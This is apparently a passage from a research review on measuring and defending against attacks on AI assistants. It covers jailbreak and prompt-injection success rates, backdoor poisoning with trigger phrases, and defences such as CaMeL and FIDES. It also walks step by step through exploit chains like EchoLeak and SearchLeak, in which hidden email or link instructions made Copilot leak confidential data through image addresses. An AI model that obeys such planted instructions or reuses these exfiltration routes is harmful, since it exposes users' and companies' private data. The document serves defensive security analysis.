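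An attacker's persistence within one conversation also affects success. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with single messages and with longer exchanges, and the models ranked differently under the two methods.

| Source | Target | Attacker | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models as agents | People, 1.8 million attempts | Agent breaks a rule | 12.7% of sessions, about 3.4% of attempts |
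| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models as agents | People, 271,588 attempts | Harmful action, usually concealed | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 published defences | Programs and people with large budgets | Varies by defence | Above 90% for most |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon, filters off | 16 AI agents, up to 320 tries per scenario | One exact, unrelated action | 34% of scenarios |
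| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 attempts from a shared test | Successful injection | 2.0% and 20.0% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 in a browser | Program, 100 attempts per environment | Successful injection | 8.0% of attacks without safeguards, 1.4% with the improved ones |
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | Successful injection | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
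| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks | No refusal | 8.5% of requests |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Research image classifier | White-box program, limited changes | Wrong label | About 26% of images, including those it got wrong unaltered |
| Skylight Cyber | Cylance antivirus, 2019 | One method, with a copy of the product | Malware passes as safe | Close to 90% of 384 files |

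Comparisons within a row are the safest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same test, and the figures with and without safeguards come from the same attacks on the same model. The results of Nasr and colleagues are an exception, because they tested each defence largely as its inventors had. Comparisons between rows are mostly meaningless. For example, 34% for Argon and 2.0% for Opus 5 do not show that Opus 5 is more robust, because Argon's attacker had 20 times as many tries and adapted its attacks to Argon's responses.

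### Are newer models harder to break?

A developer's newer models are usually harder to attack than its older ones. The same attacker failed in 1% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 6% against 3.7 Flash, 10% against 3.8 Flash and 66% against Argon, although Argon is also a larger step up in capability than the others. Anthropic's reported attack success rate for 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's budget model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has also become much better at ignoring hidden commands, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

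Most of this evidence comes from the developers, but some comes from elsewhere. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, whose team included staff of both government institutes and several developers, 45% of stored attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to write compliance records, and found an average success rate of 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% on OpenAI's much older GPT-4o. These two models differ in both age and developer, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Sonnet 5 was also more vulnerable to some attacks than its average suggests. Four kinds of attack worked on it at most 5% of the time, so the remaining attacks must have worked far more often.

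Newer models do not always do much better. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 in the 15-attempt test, with an attack success rate of 20.0% compared with 20.8%. Without its safeguards, Opus 4.8 was less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, according to the blogger cozypet, who cites Anthropic's report. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its production safeguards.

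A buyer also cannot rely on a model's general ability as a sign that it will resist attack. Among the Arena's models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to attack. Kurakin and colleagues successfully attacked Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both capable models from 2026, in almost every scenario they tried. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than how new or capable the model is.

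A product can become easier to break even if its builder changes nothing, because attackers get newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, and in 34% when the attacker was Argon.

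## How much can a test result prove?

Testers make a limited number of attempts, and a customer wants to know what will happen in all later ones. Testers can use statistics to estimate this if the later attempts resemble the tested ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to try something different.

### When an attacker can keep trying

Suppose that an attack works with probability *p* each time, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and therefore works at least once with probability

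1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The scammer can make 100 attempts on the email assistant by sending 100 emails, which costs almost nothing.

The formula assumes the same *p* for every target, which is rarely true. On Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula would predict 99% success after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some targets probably broke after a few attempts while others resisted, and further attempts add little against the resistant ones. In the extreme case, one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1% whether each request is tried once or 100 times.

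Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this spread. They make *n* attempts at each harmful request and fit a curve to the success probabilities. If a share *S* of the requests has worked at least once after *n* attempts, their estimate for a larger number *N* is

1 − (1 − *S*)(*n*/*N*)^*α*

The fitted curve gives *α*, which is small when many requests almost never succeed. With *α* = 0.4, a model that complies with half the requests after 100 attempts at each would comply with about 80% after 1,000. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result after 1,000, their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

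They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes superficial changes to a request's wording did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test report that gives only single-attempt success rates can therefore mislead a builder about which attack to worry about.

Even "success in five attempts" has two meanings. Most researchers count a success if any of the five attempts works, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a success only if all five work, to measure how consistent an attack is. For an attack that works half the time, the first method gives 97% and the second gives 3%. A company defending a mailbox needs the first figure, because a scammer only has to succeed once.

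### When no attack succeeds

If all *n* attacks in a test fail, *p* may still be above zero. The usual approach is to calculate an upper limit for *p*, the value at which all *n* attacks would fail 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 failed attacks, the limit is just under 1%. Statisticians call this limit a 95% confidence bound, and 3/*n* approximates it well when *n* is larger than about 30.

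Medical researchers use the same shortcut for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such trials, warns that seeing no side effects does not mean the treatment is harmless. It advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long, and both questions also apply to a red team's tests.

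A builder whose assistant resisted 300 attacks can claim that *p* is below about 1%, but an attack with *p* = 1% has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the builder would need about 5,800 failed attacks in a row.

Commercial services also receive far more requests than anyone can test. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A query that the model usually refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, so their method estimates that probability for each query instead of recording only a pass or a fail. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to predict how the highest would grow with more queries. When they used 900 queries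 to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are imprecise but more useful than a report that all 900 queries passed.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to 7,725 prompts, using 30% of them to predict the risk from the rest. The prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and were split at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The experiment is good evidence that the method can predict how a model handles new wordings of familiar requests, but weaker evidence that it can do so for new kinds of request.

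### Attackers don't choose at random

All these calculations assume that the tested attempts are a random sample of the ones to come. In a drug trial, researchers can try to recruit patients who resemble the people who will take the drug. Nobody can draw a representative sample of attacks, because attackers have not invented all of them yet and will choose whichever ones work. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt, and assume that queries after release come from the same source as the tested ones.

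The error can be very large. For the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, a confidence bound calculated from a fixed set of attacks would have been correct for that set but useless to a customer. A larger set would have narrowed the bound without making it more relevant.

Attempts are also not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and gains one percentage point after each failed attempt. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 90%, whereas the simple formula with *p* = 1% gives 18%.

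Testers can also mislead themselves by repeating one attack. If they send the same email 300 times and it always fails, the bound applies only to that email, so they need to report how many different attacks they tried as well as how many attempts they made.

One verified attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks show only that those attackers could not succeed with the time and access they had. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat a defence as broken if a single adaptive method beats it. They contrast this with cryptography, where researchers define security against every possible attacker within a stated limit on computing power. Some machine-learning models have a similar guarantee, but it applies to input changes up to a stated size rather than to attackers with limited computing power.

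### A guarantee against small changes

A model has certified robustness if someone can prove that no input change below a stated size alters its output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain such a proof for a large image classifier without analysing the network itself. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.
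2. Have the ordinary classifier label each noisy copy.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.

Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label. If *p* is above one half, the answer stays the same for every altered photograph within a distance of

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. To measure the distance between two photographs, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. (This is the simple form of the formula, which treats all the other labels as a single rival.)

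The proof works because altering the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with *σ*, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the classifier must still give the leading label to many of the new copies. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that would lose the most votes from a shift of length *d*. Even that classifier would give the leading label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*) of the new copies, where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. That share is above one half whenever *d* is less than *R*.

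With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half of one grey level out of 255. The guarantee would also cover a change of 163 levels to a single value. It wouldn't cover a 20 × 20 pixel sticker that moves each value beneath it by half its range, because that change has a length of about 17, far more than the radius of 0.64.

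Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When every copy gets the same label, the lower limit comes from the same calculation as the bound for 300 failed attacks. The calculation is sound here because the testers generate the noise themselves, which makes the copies a random sample. The theorem accounts for the attacker's choices, so the sample does not need to represent them.

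The best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of the ImageNet photographs and labelled 67% of unaltered ones correctly. At a radius of 3.0, only 12% were certified, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 44%, because larger radii need more noise. An attacker can still alter a photograph within the radius until the vote is nearly tied and the system declines to answer, which at an airport gate would mean a queue for manual checks.

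According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have since obtained larger radii by training the classifier on adversarial examples and choosing the amount of noise more carefully. They have also varied the noise to certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others. However, several papers have proved negative results about smoothing. The newer work on language models by Feng, Jones and their colleagues estimates risk, and these estimates can be wrong in ways that a proof cannot.

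Such a guarantee is of little use for free-form language. A word can't change by a fraction the way a pixel's brightness can, and Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour a lot and unpredictably. There is also no good measure of distance between texts, since adding "not" to an instruction changes one word but reverses its meaning. A limit on distance makes sense for photographs because the attacker often wants the altered photograph to look the same to a person, but a scammer who writes to the email assistant has no original message to stay close to and can write anything. The vote is also a problem, because 100,000 noisy copies of an email might produce 100,000 different summaries, with none more common than the others.

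A narrower guarantee is still possible. For example, one could prove that a phishing filter's verdict will stay the same if a few words are replaced with listed synonyms. That proof would not cover a fraudster who rewrites the whole sentence.

### Behaviour that no test triggers

Even a determined attacker with a large budget is unlikely to find a backdoor by testing, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied how much training data an attacker has to tamper with to plant a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

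Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

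In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The model mostly kept refusing when they used a phrase that resembled the trigger. This makes it hard for testers to find the trigger with an adaptive attack, which depends on seeing which attempts come closest, because a near miss looks like any other refusal. Guessing is also very unlikely to work. If the trigger is three words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, so a million different guesses have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one.

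The study does not show that the models on sale contain backdoors. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, the largest commercial models are probably much bigger than 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers add before release. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language, and earlier research on whether backdoors survive is inconclusive. But a customer should not treat a good red-team result as evidence that a model has no backdoor. More relevant evidence would be records of where the training data came from and how the supplier filtered it, and the results of methods designed to detect backdoors in the finished model.

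### When a result expires

A test result describes one version of a product. Feng and colleagues note that their own estimates hold only for the attacker, model, judge and set of requests used to produce them. Results for a commercial service depend on more conditions than these.

If the supplier replaces the model behind the email assistant, every measured success rate is out of date, even if the product keeps its name. A new system prompt or filter can have the same effect. Anthropic's improved safeguards made Opus 4.5 much harder to attack in a browser, and a later change could undo that improvement. If the builder lets the assistant create calendar invitations, the scammer gets another route for sending confidential text outside the company, one the old tests didn't cover. Because attackers' models improve too, a result needs an expiry date even if the builder changes nothing.

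Some test results remain valid after the supplier changes the model. For example, if ordinary code holds every outgoing message until an employee approves it, a test of that code still applies. A builder can avoid a lot of retesting by recording what each result depends on and repeating only the tests that a change affects. For a rented model, this requires the supplier to announce changes or let the builder stay on a fixed version.

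### What a sound report contains

In 2026, government institutes published guidance on reporting tests, but it mostly concerns a different kind of test. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on running standard sets of questions and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gave advice for outside evaluators, agreed among ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It explicitly leaves out red teaming, most of the extra problems of testing agents, and the interpretation of results, which are the parts a buyer of the email assistant would most need.

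Much of the advice still applies. The network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, test under conditions close to real use, and check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also covers red teaming. It says evaluators should report their purpose, method, exact settings, uncertainty, limitations and conflicts of interest.

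Applied to the email assistant, a sound report might contain the following (the figures are invented):

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | An outsider who can only send email cannot make the assistant forward confidential mail |
| System | Model version, system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and dates of testing |
| Attackers | Two people and an automated attacker, who knew the defences and saw the assistant's replies |
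| Effort | 20 mailbox scenarios, with up to 300 attempts at each and 40 basic ideas |
| Definition of success | A secret phrase reaches the testers' inbox at least once |
| Result | Success in 3 of 20 scenarios (15%), with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 38% |
| Not tested | Backdoors, languages other than English, attachments |
| Interests | The builder paid the testers and read a draft |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, prompt, filters, tools or permissions, or six months |

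The confidence interval is wide because only 20 scenarios were tested. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which is compatible with a true score between 74% and 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical models for evaluation, warns that common analyses can mix up different notions of performance, such as success on the tested items and success on the wider set they represent, and can misstate the uncertainty. The 15% in the table is exact for the 20 mailboxes tested. The interval estimates the rate for similar mailboxes attacked in the same way and does not allow for a cleverer attacker.

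The public version of a test report should not include the working attacks. ISED suggests giving developers the full details of vulnerabilities, sharing sensitive material with trusted bodies under controls, and publishing enough for everyone else to judge the method. It also recommends keeping part of a test set private, because a developer that trains on published questions can make its model look better than it is. A customer can reasonably accept a report that omits the wording of the attacks, but a report is much harder to use if it omits the number of attempts.

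### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

A test report supports one claim, while a customer has to decide whether the whole service is acceptable. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A security case does the same for a system under attack. For the email assistant, the main claim might be that an outsider who can only send email cannot get confidential mail out of the company unless an employee approves it. The builder would divide this into smaller claims and support each with suitable evidence:

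- Ordinary code holds every message to an outside address, and the model cannot switch it off. The evidence is a code review and conventional tests.
- The assistant has no other way to send data out, such as a calendar invitation or an image that loads from a stranger's server. The evidence is a list of every tool and network connection, and a penetration test that looks for missing ones.
- Someone notices when a tool or connection changes, and repeats the affected tests. The evidence is the record of past changes.

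None of these claims depends on how often the model obeys a hostile email or whether it contains a backdoor. This is the argument's main strength, because the builder's weakest evidence is about the model's behaviour.

The model matters again if the builder wants to make the stronger claim that confidential mail almost never leaves, with or without approval. Suppose red-team tests show that the model obeys 30% of hostile emails, and a trial shows that employees approve 10% of suspicious messages. The combined risk is 3% (30% × 10%) only if employees also approve 10% of the messages that hostile emails produce. They may approve far more, because the scammer writes the email to fool the model and to make the outgoing message look routine. The builder has to test both steps together, with attackers who know about both.

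Government guidance is moving towards combining evidence in this way. The international network recommends a layered approach that combines automated tests with other methods. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems through testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST was accepting comments on it until October 2026.

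A common objection to safety cases is that the company that wants to sell the product usually writes them, and it will look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws. One remedy is to require each safety case to state what evidence would prove it wrong, and to pay someone else to look for that evidence. A single unlisted network connection, for example, would disprove the email assistant's safety case.

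## What has been exploited in commercial AI products, and which designs limit the damage?

Most of the well-documented attacks on commercial AI products are demonstrations by security researchers, who reported the flaw to the supplier and published after it was fixed. Criminals and ordinary businesses have also attacked AI products for gain, but there is little public evidence of how much harm they did. The most serious demonstrations worked only because the model followed instructions in a stranger's text and the software around it had ordinary weaknesses, so the builder could have stopped them at several points.

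### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found a way to steal that data by sending an employee a single email, an attack it named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it from public accounts:

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like a normal business request to a person. Microsoft's detector for prompt injections lets it through.
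2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about an internal matter. Copilot retrieves the email together with confidential files.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer, and does not mention the email.
4. An output filter removes links to outside sites, but misses this one because it is in a less common format.
5. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the address points to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the attacker's address on the app's behalf. The request delivers the confidential details to the attacker's server.

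The employee didn't have to click anything, and the attacker didn't need an account. Two of the failures were in models. The detector let the email through, and the language model followed the instructions in it. The other two, in the link filter and the list of approved sites, were the kind of mistake that web security testers were looking for long before language models existed.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published, and said it knew of no attack on a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, although both describe an attack that needs no account and no action by the victim.

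### A second leak from Copilot

A year later, the security firm Varonis found a similar way to extract data through Copilot's search feature for companies. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack, in which an employee had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained a search query with instructions, which Copilot followed as if the employee had typed them. It searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

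The rest of the attack used two conventional web flaws. First, Microsoft's software made such images harmless only after the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. Second, the approved sites included Bing, whose image search would fetch any address given to it. This second flaw is server-side request forgery, the same type that Microsoft's own red team found in a video product.

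Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak was a demonstration. Varonis, a firm that sells data security, showed that an attacker could obtain the subject line of an email containing a security code, which might be enough to take over another account. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. The flaw has since been fixed.

The resemblance is awkward for Microsoft because EchoLeak had already shown that attackers could get data out through an approved service that fetches other addresses, and the list of approved services still included another one.

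### Default passwords and open databases

Some companies have left their AI products' data where anyone could access it without having to fool a model. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet with no password. It held users' chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

A few months later, two researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, got through a staff login for McHire, a hiring chatbot that McDonald's restaurants use, by entering "123456" as both username and password. A second flaw let them read other applicants' records by changing a number in a request, which made as many as 64 million records accessible. Both cases are researchers' findings and do not show that criminals took the data.

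As with the flaw in LiteLLM's gateway, a conventional penetration test should find weaknesses like these, but grading the chatbot's answers would not.

Protection can also be uneven within one product. In March 2026, the security firm Rein Security examined a large retailer's shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, a filter limited conversations in the main chat window to shopping, but users could reach the same assistant through the search box, where filtering was weaker. Rein did not name the retailer, so the claim is hard to check.

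### Attacks for gain

The best evidence of real-world exploitation comes from advertising. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft's researchers found that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that in 60 days they found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in fields including finance, health care and law. An assistant that stores preferences between conversations may then favour the company in later answers, and the user has no reason to suspect it. How well the prompts work varies between assistants and has changed as suppliers have improved their defences.

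Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools to target agents. In October 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, described emails found by the security firm Barracuda that tried to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant. These emails prove that someone is attempting such attacks, but they are much weaker evidence than a confirmed theft.

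A supplier can also be the attacker. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider sent visiting agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

Other stories are false. Widely shared screenshots in 2026 appeared to show customers getting free programming help from the McDonald's and Chipotle service chatbots. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites a source who said McDonald's had found no evidence of this, and Chipotle said its chatbot did not use generative AI. Users did get past the limits on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and used the language model behind it for free. Amazon bore most of the loss, although researchers also got Rufus to list places to buy dangerous chemicals.

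### What the newest breach survey counts

IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations it studied had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The Ponemon Institute, which carried out the study, sampled 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they came from 17 industries and 16 countries. The figure does not apply to companies in general, because the sample excludes those that had no breach or never noticed one.

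The most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud systems (27%). IBM concludes that the systems around the model are the most vulnerable part. The cases above fit this conclusion, but the survey probably undercounts attacks on the model itself, because a company can trace a stolen key more easily than an attack like EchoLeak, which would have looked to the employee like a broken image.

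In the previous year's edition (IBM, 2025), the share was 13%, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper AI access controls. The increase may come from more attacks, but wider use of AI would also raise the share, and the sample changes each year. IBM sells security services and sponsors the study.

### Where each measure would have cut the path

Several measures could have interrupted EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral match measures to the attack steps they should stop, but they call this mapping theoretical and ran no experiments. The table below shows where seven common measures apply along the attack path.

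| Measure | Effect on EchoLeak | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Copilot never retrieves a stranger's email when answering about internal matters | Some answers need outside email |
| Separation of untrusted text | The email cannot influence which actions the assistant takes | The email can still influence what the answer contains |
| Output filter | The filter removes the link from the answer | The attacker may find a format that it misses |
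| Restricted outgoing links | The app refuses to load the image | One approved service that forwards requests reopens the route |
| Human approval | The employee has to allow the outside request | A busy employee may allow it without looking |
| Logging | Investigators can see the email, the answer and the request | The data has already gone |
| Rapid withdrawal | The supplier switches off the feature after the first report | Customers lose the feature, and earlier thefts stand |

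Least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task requires, takes effect earliest. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot does not use email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But an employee who asks about a possible new client may then get an answer that ignores the client's own email.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, which makes the list a useful check on a design. Least privilege can remove the first or second, and restricting outgoing links removes the third.

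The restriction on links is useful because ordinary code enforces it, whatever the model writes. Amazon stopped a similar leak from its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Users then have to find cited documents themselves. Microsoft instead kept a list of approved sites, and both Copilot attacks got through it. A builder who uses a list has to check what each approved service will do with an address that a stranger supplies.

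Separating untrusted text is easy to do badly. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting outside text between tags and telling the model never to obey anything inside them. They call this a hard separation, but Nasr and colleagues nearly always got past a similar method called spotlighting.

Requiring human approval for actions would have helped only if Microsoft had treated loading an image as an action. Even when an assistant asks for approval, the employee may not be able to see the attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that a draft reply can contain secrets encoded in characters that the screen doesn't show. They also expect approval to work worse through a smartwatch or a voice assistant than on a desktop computer.

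Logs are useful only if someone keeps them at the point where the data leaves. In ShadowLeak, another demonstration from 2025, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's website. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the victim's browser or on the company's own network. To investigate such a leak, a customer needs the supplier's logs, and should check before buying that it can get them.

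Being able to disable a feature quickly matters because repairs take time. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak fully, and OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak within about two months of the report. Only the supplier can repair a hosted product, but a customer could protect itself sooner with a switch that stops the assistant from reading outside email. Microsoft reportedly added such an option after EchoLeak.

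### CaMeL: planning before reading

A stronger form of separation keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, have since tested it with newer models. Suppose an employee tells the email assistant to summarise today's messages about a contract and send the summary to a manager. With CaMeL, the request would go through four steps:

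1. A planning model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It sees no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them under a name that the planning model can use without seeing the contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
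4. The interpreter keeps track of where every piece of data came from. Before it sends the summary, it checks a security policy, for example that the manager is allowed to read all the messages that went into it.

If one message contains an instruction to forward the acquisition thread to a stranger, the second model may well follow it. But that model can only write text, and the program has no step that sends anything to a stranger. The program can include alternative actions, depending for example on whether a deadline has passed, and a hostile message can affect which of them runs but can't add a new one.

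More cleverly worded injections do not weaken this protection, because it does not rely on how often injections succeed against the model. However, the interpreter must have no flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of this language make it difficult to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

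### The cost in finished tasks

Planning without seeing the data makes some tasks harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates jobs to several others. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write instructions for handling a tool's output before it knows what that output looks like. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format, and the losses would have been larger without these descriptions.

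On a separate set of tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without CaMeL, so they were too weak to measure CaMeL's benefit for the best models.

FIDES, a related design, labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks important actions once untrusted data could have influenced the decision to take them. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against one running FIDES with its rules switched on.

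They also report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, which makes the protection sound free. But that comparison is with a basic agent under the same security rules. Against an agent with no rules at all, the loss was large:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Unprotected agent | FIDES with its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
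| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

GPT-4o is now an old model, and some of its failures came from confusing the names under which data was stored. OpenAI's o1, which was better at reasoning, completed 68% of the travel tasks under the same rules. This result and the smaller losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues found for the strongest models suggest that protective designs now reduce performance less than they did.

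Better models will not remove all of it, because in some tasks the right action depends on what the untrusted text says. If a customer asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to get the amount and the payee from the file. About 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks are like this, compared with 5% of its office tasks. FIDES can handle some of them by limiting what reaches the planning model. For example, a second model reads the inbox and returns only a yes or no on whether it contains a meeting request. An attacker can make that answer wrong but cannot use it to send the planning model new instructions.

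Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because a stranger's message should rarely determine its sequence of actions. Few tasks in AgentDojo's office set depend on a message in this way, which supports their expectation, although FIDES with GPT-4o still lost 16 points on that set.

### What still gets through

CaMeL on its own would probably not have stopped EchoLeak. During the attack, Copilot followed its usual steps of searching for documents, writing an answer and displaying it. The second model in CaMeL would have read the hostile email next to the confidential files, and could have written the same image address into the answer. To prevent that, the builder also has to block outside images or write a policy that treats displaying one as sending data out. Alternatively, a separate copy of the model could read each document, so that a hostile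 email never shares a prompt with confidential files.

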